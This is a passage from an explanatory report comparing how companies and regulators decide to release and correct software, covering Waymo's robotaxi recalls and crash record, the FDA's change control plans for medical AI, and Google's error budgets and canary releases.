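The board decides whether and how a release happens. It can exclude driving in dense fog or on certain roads, cap the total miles the fleet may drive, give some cities more of those miles than others, and set the pace of a staged rollout. The split between cities matters because the same software can be riskier in one city than another, for example where rain is heavier.

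According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats this analysis before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters an entirely new area or introduces a new vehicle platform. Reviewers can reuse data from earlier releases if the old software's behavior is still relevant. A major change to the vehicle, such as a new set of sensors, may lead to an additional review.

In California, Waymo also needs permission from the state. In November 2025, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed it to operate across the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Waymo expanded into the new areas gradually. It also introduced freeway trips gradually that month, starting with selected riders (FOX 11, *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*).

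### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles there without a human driver. The comparison includes every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | Fewer crashes |
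|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |

The last row is based on very few crashes. If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. With a count that small, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, Waymo had about 185, compared with an expected 1,025 for human drivers, so the interval is 79% to 85%. These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark, which could matter more.

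Waymo builds that benchmark from police reports in the areas where it operates. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* explains that the company adjusts for location and road type, leaves out freeways, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts this last correction at 32%. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. The comparison can't fully account for the time of day, and almost none of the driving was in snow.

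Some critics object to using the average driver as a benchmark. Human drivers include distracted people in old cars, so part of the gap in accident rates may come from modern automatic braking and expensive sensors, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It matters less for judging whether a city would have fewer injuries if Waymo trips replaced ordinary car trips.

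The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently analyzed 50 million miles that Waymo drove between 2021 and 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's figure. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The study doesn't cover the newer miles, but it makes it unlikely that the gap between Waymo and human drivers is a product of Waymo's method. David Harkey, the institute's president, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

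### What the record can't show about deaths

At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would be just short of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, and Waymo's record includes a death if fault is ignored. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Counting this death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads.

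Clubic notes that Waymo's cars still haven't driven enough miles for the company to report fatal crashes separately, so Waymo's 95% figure combines them with serious-injury crashes. Because similar crashes cause both, it's reasonable to expect fewer deaths as well, but this is an inference from the injury data.

The inference is weakest for failures that human drivers rarely have. By the 3/n rule, a disaster that has never occurred in 271 million miles could still occur as often as once every 90 million miles, or about twice a year at Waymo's current mileage.

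Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* also reports that Dave Cortese, a California state senator, thought Waymo was "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding so quickly.

### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past buses that were signaling this way.

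A software update that Waymo released on 20 August had caused this. It changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way when they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo described this in its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

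| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all the cars in stages |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

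The correction took eight weeks from the first incident. Police issued 12 citations in that time, and nobody was hit. Since the behavior appeared only with the August release, a rollback might have stopped it sooner, but it would also have undone any improvements in the release.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media. Its investigators had one report, but reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere.

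The school district in Austin counted 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, one of them moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, according to The Robot Report. Five came after Waymo had told the district about its software updates. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day, while Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

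In January, Waymo was still driving in Austin while school buses were picking up students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. At 7:55 a.m., a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix had dealt with a software fault, but this error was made by the remote assistant.

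Five human drivers also passed the same bus. If the standard is to do better than the average driver, Waymo's cars may well have met it. But unlike one driver's error, a faulty release puts the same mistake in thousands of cars at once. The law also requires every driver to stop, whether or not others do.

Later in 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo therefore hadn't removed all the causes. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the fleet has driven much further since.

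### Recalling software

In an ordinary recall, a carmaker tells NHTSA about a defect, writes to the owners and repairs the cars for free. Some owners take months to bring their cars in, and others never do. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no other owners to notify, and it updates the cars remotely. Every car had received the new software more than three weeks before Waymo filed the school bus recall.

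The recall still put the cause, the dates and the number of vehicles on the public record. It also gave NHTSA a specific remedy to assess, as the agency is doing in the later inquiry.

A recall can also restrict where and when the cars drive before engineers have corrected the fault. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated flood risk. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, lists these limits as an interim remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to add a description of the final remedy to the filing. In May Waymo had to suspend service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first limits were too narrow.

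### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's corrections worked less well on freeways. Its cars began entering lanes closed for construction, and in May 2026 Waymo stopped freeway trips. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles over at least 13 such incidents, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). It made changes and resumed freeway trips in July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a highway south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too (Engadget, *Waymo is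 pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the problem, and recalled them again over failures to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. Its only remedy for the closed-lane problem was still to keep the cars off freeways.

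Waymo had therefore been wrong to judge its summer fix good enough to resume service. The 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't measure this failure, because the comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. It excludes a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting the workers.

### Cruise

Cruise, a company owned by General Motors and Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost its permission to operate within a month of a crash on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

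Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed video that ended at the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. An investigation by Cruise's lawyers later found that its staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor connection and had relied on it instead of describing what happened. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

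Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to update their software so that they would remain stopped after a crash like this one. The update was fairly simple, but the company never recovered its position, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

A regulator that lets a company operate under conditions depends on the company for much of its evidence. Once the DMV couldn't trust Cruise's account of one crash, it had little reason to trust the rest of Cruise's safety data. Waymo faced a similar test of its candor on 23 January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and sent the required written report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo kept operating.

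### Waymo as its own judge

Waymo's critics accept much of its crash data but object to how much the company decides for itself. Waymo chooses the criteria, sets the pass marks, keeps them private and judges whether it has met them. The people who approve a release work for a company that wants to grow, and they can honestly misjudge a fix, as they did with the freeways. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that published crash totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and minor incidents.

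Outsiders also learn less about events that don't end in a crash. Since 2021 a federal order has required Waymo to report crashes, which the order defines as any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. The order doesn't cover a car passing a stopped school bus without touching anyone, though that may be a better warning of a future death than a scraped bumper.

Favarò and colleagues reply that Waymo separates the people who build the argument from those who test it. A team of safety specialists who didn't design or run the evaluations writes the safety case and looks for weaknesses in the methods. The owners of those methods check that the team has described them correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues also present publishing the criteria as a step toward common standards. Separating these roles should catch some errors, but every reviewer they describe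 works inside the company, and readers can't check a result against a target that Waymo hasn't published.

Waymo also has its crash record as evidence, which the insurers' institute broadly confirmed for the earlier miles. This record is better evidence than any description of a review process, but it is available only after the cars have been on the road. It can't show whether the next release is ready or whether a particular fix has worked.

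Waymo no longer decides alone whether its cars can drive on California freeways. The DMV's ban stays in force until the company shows that its corrections work. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the department will then decide whether they can return.

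## Medical AI approved together with its future changes: the FDA's change control plans

Waymo can put new software in its cars without first asking the federal car safety regulator. A company that sells medical software in the US often has to ask the FDA first, because the agency authorizes each medical device as a particular product. A change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission.

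This rule suits a hip implant better than software built by **machine learning**, in which a program learns patterns from examples, such as thousands of labeled scans. Makers improve the software by retraining it on more examples, and any retraining can change its answer for any patient. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, while AI devices usually change over their lives.

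A **predetermined change control plan** lets the FDA authorize some of those changes in advance. The maker describes the changes it expects and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, in the same act that let the FDA require earlier confirmatory trials for drugs.

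The FDA finalized its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The current edition, dated 18 August 2025 according to the National Law Review, keeps the same three-part plan. The guidance isn't binding, but the exemption from new submissions is part of the law. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) emphasize that the exemption applies only if makers carry out the changes exactly as planned.

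### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must also explain how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether all customers will get the same version.

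The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect new data and retrain, test and release the software, along with the acceptance criteria for each change. The maker has to keep the test data separate from the training data, because software can do well on cases it was trained on but badly on new ones.

The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Two changes that are harmless separately could cause problems together, for instance if one makes an alarm more sensitive and the other lets it accept noisier signals.

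| Proposed change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy | Generally yes |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | Generally yes |
| Naming a specific group of the original patients as suitable, after retraining on more data from that group | Possibly |
| Treating a new kind of patient or condition | Generally no |
| Changing the device's intended use | No |

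The FDA illustrates the limits of these plans with a hypothetical intensive-care alarm that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it under an authorized plan and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. This could be very useful, but the maker needs a new submission before it can advertise the ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions and the FDA had never agreed on how well they must perform.

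### When an update fails its own test

In another version of the example, the maker wants to reduce false alarms. It has to show that the new version's **sensitivity**, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original detected 90% and the margin were five percentage points, the new version would have to detect at least 85%.

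If the retrained alarm detects 90 of 100 test emergencies, it looks as good as the original. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%, so the maker can't rule out a sensitivity below 85%, and the update fails. If it detects 360 of 400, the lower end of the interval is about 87%, and the update passes. A maker with too little test data may therefore have to hold back a good update.

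The FDA asks makers to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. If each update only had to come within five percentage points of the previous version's sensitivity, five passing updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 65%. Comparing each update with the original device prevents this.

If an update misses its criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. Patients lose only the hoped-for improvement, since hospitals keep using a version that has already passed. A maker that releases a significant change outside the plan without a new submission is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the device.

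However, the maker may repeat a test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, someone mislabeled the test data. But if an inadequate update has a 2.5% chance of passing one test by luck, it has about a 7% chance of passing at least one of three. Developers can also learn from a test set they use repeatedly. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this, but it doesn't check the results before each release, and it doesn't plan to reassess those updates when the maker next submits an application.

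### Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, without surgery. The FDA authorized it with a change control plan, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its diagnostic model was later updated under that plan.

The plan defined the kinds of changes the maker could make. Developers then retrained and tuned the software on one set of patients and tested it on another, with no patient in both. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. Before release, the developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

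Comparing results by group matters because an overall score can hide a serious loss in one group. Suppose sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients with the disease, and rises from 90% to 93% in everyone else. Overall sensitivity rises slightly, to 90.7%, although the software now misses three times as many cases in the smaller group. But a small group may contribute only a few dozen patients to the test, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

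Fibresolve's targets are also minimums, so an update can pass without being more accurate than the original. Authorizing a plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the device will improve.

The FDA recommends that makers of devices with a plan use the labeling to tell users that the plan exists and that updates may change how the device performs. After an update, the maker should describe what changed, the data behind the change and how the device now performs. Doctors need this information because an update could change a patient's result between two visits even if the disease hasn't changed. The FDA also asks makers whether they will rerun old cases and report any differences that matter for treatment.

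### Few devices have plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices in FDA databases that were authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies probably counted different sets of devices, but in both the great majority had no plan.

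Some makers may not need a change control plan, because changes too small to require a submission don't require a plan either. Others may find it hard to specify and test their improvements years ahead. Dabek and colleagues call the low number of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified.

They also checked what the public can learn about the 43 plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% listed the planned changes, 83% reported a protocol and 74% a way of notifying users. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labeling or instructions, which a busy radiologist could easily miss, and only 30% contacted users directly.

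### Recalls of AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 authorized AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

They also found more recalls among devices that makers had not tested on patients before authorization. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a separate cohort study, likewise found that missing information about clinical studies was one of the strongest predictors of a recall. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, makers reported clinical performance studies for only about half of the devices authorized by August 2024.

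Other differences between devices could explain part of the association in these studies. A recall can also result from a maker's caution, and a software recall may require only an update, as it did for Waymo. But early recalls suggest that the original tests missed some problems that soon appeared in ordinary use. A change control plan relies on similar tests, so a maker whose first test was unrepresentative could repeat the mistake with every update.

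### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of medical AI performing poorly in a new hospital is a model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which was meant to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using records from about 38,000 hospital stays.

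Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83%, and guessing would give 50%. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

Epic responded that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert level would have let Michigan trade missed cases against false alarms, but it couldn't have improved the 63%, which doesn't depend on the alert level. In 2022 Epic released a revised model with a different definition of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. In 2024 the FDA authorized another company's AI tool for sepsis.

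The FDA had not authorized Epic's original model, so a change control plan wouldn't have applied to it. The case still shows that test results from one group of hospitals may not hold in the next. Local training helps, and a change control plan can allow it, but each hospital then has its own version and fewer patients to test it on.

### Speed and monitoring

Makers argue that delaying corrections also harms patients, because a device keeps making avoidable errors while a finished update waits for authorization. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients.

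In its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), the trade group AdvaMed adds that AI devices already fall under the rules that apply to all medical devices after release, including the duty to report adverse events such as injuries. But *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database doesn't capture it. A device can become less accurate without any update if a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients.

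A single hospital may also find a decline hard to detect. Suppose a hospital has 20 emergencies a month that the intensive care alarm should catch, and the alarm's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Expected misses rise from two a month to four, but the hospital would see four or more in about 13% of months even at 90% sensitivity. Across 50 similar hospitals, misses would rise from about 100 a month to 200, too large an increase to be chance. To detect it, the maker needs every hospital to identify and report the emergencies the alarm missed. Waymo gets much of the equivalent data automatically from its own cars.

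Nong and colleagues found in a 2025 study in *Health Affairs* that only about 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. A single check also can't reveal a later decline in accuracy.

*Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) quotes senior FDA officials who wrote that AI should be monitored where it is used. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also covers monitoring for changes in the data, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. But its guidance on change control plans is much more definite about testing an update than about what happens afterwards. The FDA expects makers to monitor performance but raises rollback only as a question for them to consider. A plan may therefore set strict criteria for accepting an update without saying when to withdraw it.

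Monitoring every device closely would be expensive, and some pose little risk. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, proposes focusing extra monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. This seems sensible, provided that someone pays for the monitoring and has the authority to act on the findings.

Generative AI makes this question more pressing, since it can answer open-ended questions and is harder to test in advance. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated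 framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA already accepts such uncertainty when it grants accelerated approval to drugs, but it requires the maker to complete a confirmatory trial. For a generative device, the evidence would have to come largely from the hospitals and patients using it.

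## Online software: Google's error budgets and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024

Companies that run online services don't usually need a regulator's permission to change their software. They can release a new version several times a day and often undo a bad one within minutes. Because they can correct faults much more easily than an aircraft maker can, they can reasonably release software with more faults. But a correction still has to reach the machines that failed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and many of them couldn't stay running long enough to download the replacement.

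### When to stop testing

In 1980 Kazuhira Okumoto and Amrit Goel treated the release date as a problem of minimizing cost. Every week of testing costs money, but a fault is cheaper to fix if testers find it before customers do. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, set out the calculation. It starts from the number of faults that testers should have found by week t:

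m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the number of faults they would find if they tested forever, and b is the detection rate, roughly the share of the remaining faults that they find each week. The team fixes a fault at cost c₁ before release and c₂ after it, and each week of testing costs c₃. If customers eventually find every fault that the testers leave, the total cost of releasing at week t is:

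C(t) = c₁m(t) + c₂[a − m(t)] + c₃t

The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero. Differentiating gives c₃ − (c₂ − c₁)m′(t) = 0, so testing should stop when:

m′(t) = c₃/(c₂ − c₁)

The left side is the number of faults testers find per week. Another week of testing costs c₃ and saves c₂ − c₁ on each fault it uncovers, so the team should stop testing when the weekly savings fall to c₃. Since m′(t) = abe^(−bt), the release date is t = (1/b) × ln[ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃].

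Suppose a program has 100 faults, the detection rate is 0.05 a week, and a week of testing costs 5 units. Testers find about five faults a week at the start. The table shows when they should stop testing.

| Extra cost of fixing a fault after release (c₂ − c₁) | Stop when weekly finds fall to | Release | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.125 | week 74 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | week 46 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 2 | week 18 | 40 |
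| 1 | 5 | at once | 100 |

Earlier release is therefore justified when faults are cheaper to fix after release. If the extra cost of fixing a fault after release falls from 10 units to 2.5, the best release date comes 28 weeks sooner and the program goes out with four times as many faults. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) cites earlier work that put the cost of a fix after release at about ten times the cost during testing. The gap should be smaller for a company that only has to update its own servers.

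The answer also depends on what the company includes in c₂. If it counts its engineers' time but not the harm to customers, the formula will favor releasing software whose faults are easy to fix but damaging. The basic model ignores the value to customers of getting the software sooner. Koch and Kubat added a penalty for late release in 1983, which makes the best release date earlier.

### The model on real projects

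The formula is harder to apply to a real project, because nobody knows a or b in advance. Jain, Manjula and Gulati (2014), in *Cost optimization of a software reliability growth model with imperfect debugging*, fitted three models to a project in which testers had found 136 faults. They assumed that a fix cost $300 before release and $900 afterwards, and that an hour of testing cost $400. The best time to release was after 26.4 hours of testing under Goel and Okumoto's model, and after 24.8 and 19.9 hours under the other two.

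Goel and Okumoto's model also estimated that the program had about 142 faults in total. Huang and Lyu describe what appears to be the same project, with the same number of faults found, the same program size and about 25 hours of computer time. They report that 188 faults had been removed after three and a half years. So when the model estimated that about six faults remained, there were at least 50. A likely reason is that the model treats every fault as equally easy to find. In the experiment that Butler and Finelli used, the later bugs were far rarer than the early ones, so a model like this will tend to underestimate how many faults remain.

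Nagaraju and Fiondella tested the formula as a team would have to use it, refitting the model as data from another project came in. Releasing at the first release point the formula gave would have cost 21% more than releasing at the best time. Waiting for 20 more updates of the model would have cut the excess to about 5%, and waiting for about 40 would have nearly eliminated it. These percentages depend on their assumption that a fix costs 150 times as much after release, which makes early release very expensive. They say that most formulas of this kind are either unused or untested. The model is more useful for showing how the cost of fixes should affect a release decision than for choosing a date.

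### A budget for failure

A service that changes every day has no single release date, so Google decides whether the risk of another change is acceptable. It sets a **service level objective** for each service, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the service's **error budget**, the amount of failure Google will accept.

Google doesn't aim for 100% reliability. Its *Embracing Risk* explains that extreme reliability is expensive and slows down new features, and that users rarely notice it because their phones and mobile networks fail more often than the service does.

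Four weeks contain 40,320 minutes, so a 99.9% target permits about 40 minutes of complete failure, or a longer period in which only some requests fail. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the rules for a fictional online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. Once the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. Thurgood says that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so a freeze should prevent many failures.

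The length of a release freeze depends on whether the company counts failures by calendar month or over a rolling window. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* lets a service resume changes when a new month begins. A service that fails completely for 45 minutes on the last day of the month can therefore release again the next day, but under Thurgood's rolling window it must wait almost four weeks.

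An error budget works much like a withdrawal trigger, but it only blocks new changes. The version already in use stays in service unless engineers decide to remove it.

### Who enforces the budget

Google designed the error budget to settle a dispute between two groups of employees. The company judges developers largely on how quickly they release new features. It judges site reliability engineers, who keep the services running, on reliability, so they have a reason to resist changes. *(Un)Reliability Budgets* (Roth, 2015), written by a Google engineer, describes how the company divides the work. Product managers set the target, an automatic monitoring system measures performance, and the reliability engineers enforce the budget. Roth says that developers begin to police themselves when the budget runs low, because another outage would delay their launches.

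Under Thurgood's policy, disagreements about the budget go to the chief technology officer. The policy requires a written investigation whenever one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, which is about eight minutes of complete failure. The team has to work on reliability if its own bug or mistake caused the service to exceed the budget. If the cause was a company-wide network failure, the team may keep developing new features, but it still can't release them during the freeze.

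*Applying the Escalation Policy*, by two other Google engineers (Tipton and Bramley, 2018), describes a looser rule. Reliability engineers block releases only if the service has used up its 30-day budget and nobody has found the cause. If half of all requests fail for an hour, that alone uses 70% of a 30-day budget, and ordinary background errors take the service over the limit. Releases can continue if engineers trace the failure to another team's bad release and that team reverses it, but feature releases stop after a week if the cause remains unknown.

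This exception makes sense when engineers have removed the cause, because a freeze would delay useful changes without preventing much. But a team in a hurry may settle on the wrong cause. In another of Tipton and Bramley's hypothetical cases, a fault triples the usual error rate. Developers spend more than a week fixing a performance problem that turns out not to be responsible, and releases don't stop until day 20.

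The company can also change the target. Roth says that a team having trouble releasing features may loosen its target, and that Google doesn't consider it an achievement to exceed a target by a wide margin. Loosening a target is sensible if it was stricter than users needed. But if a team does so just after missing the target, the error budget no longer limits releases.

### Do companies obey their budgets?

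Many companies had not adopted reliability targets by 2020. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports a survey in which nearly 54% of respondents did not use service level objectives, though half of those planned to adopt them. Among companies that did use them, 40% had done so for a year or less. Google collaborated on the survey and promotes the method, so it had little reason to understate adoption.

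The survey's main findings concern whether companies have targets, which is weaker evidence than a record of how often they stop releasing after missing one. Roth and Thurgood explain what teams should do, but neither says how many freezes Google has imposed. According to TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*, a Google engineer named Ferguson includes "actually do the thing you said you would" among the method's steps, which suggests that teams do not always follow through.

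These rules may also have changed. A completely rewritten edition of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes how the company's practices have evolved over a decade.

An error budget is therefore best understood as an agreement within a company. No outsider has to approve the target or check the freeze. The ability to leave may protect users of a game well enough, but it would be much weaker protection for people who depend on software they didn't choose, such as hospital patients.

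### Releasing to a few users first

Engineers call the first stage of a staged rollout a **canary**, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes it as a comparison between the small group that gets the new version and everyone else, the control group. If the canary produces many more errors than the control, the company stops and reverses the rollout.

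Suppose a fault breaks 20% of requests for 30 minutes before engineers remove it. The effect on the error budget depends on how many users have the new version.

| Share of requests using the new version | Budget used (minutes of complete failure) | Number of such faults that a 40-minute budget can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 134 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 672 |

If a company releases an update to 1% of users first, a failure at that stage uses a hundredth as much of the error budget. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* points out that the company can use the budget it saves to launch features more quickly. In Okumoto and Goel's terms, this limited first release, called a canary, lowers the cost of a fault after release, so it justifies less testing beforehand.

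The table's comparison holds only if engineers notice the fault equally quickly in each case, which isn't always true. The game in Thurgood's example receives about 25 requests a minute. A 1% canary would get only about seven in half an hour, and there is a one-in-five chance that none of the seven would fail. A 5% canary would get about 37, enough to make missing the fault very unlikely. Large services can have the same problem, but only with rare faults. If a fault broke one request in 10,000, it would appear in the game's 1% canary about once every four weeks.

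The canary trial also has to resemble normal use. Google warns that some faults appear only under heavy load, so a trial in the middle of the night may miss them. It also discourages comparing the service before and after a full release, because something else may have changed in the meantime. Google suggests that engineers watch no more than about a dozen measurements. If the limits on these measurements are too strict, the system rejects good releases, and operators may start to ignore it.

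### Feature flags and rollback

A **feature flag** is a switch in the software that turns a feature on or off without requiring a new version. Developers can release the code with the feature switched off, turn it on for 1% of users, and turn it off again if something goes wrong. Turning the feature off can be faster than replacing the software, and it keeps the other changes in the same release.

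But changing a flag also changes a running system. Google says that releases of new programs and new settings trigger most of its incidents, so a company that tests its code carefully but changes flags for everyone at once still risks an incident. A flag also can't help if the software crashes before reading it.

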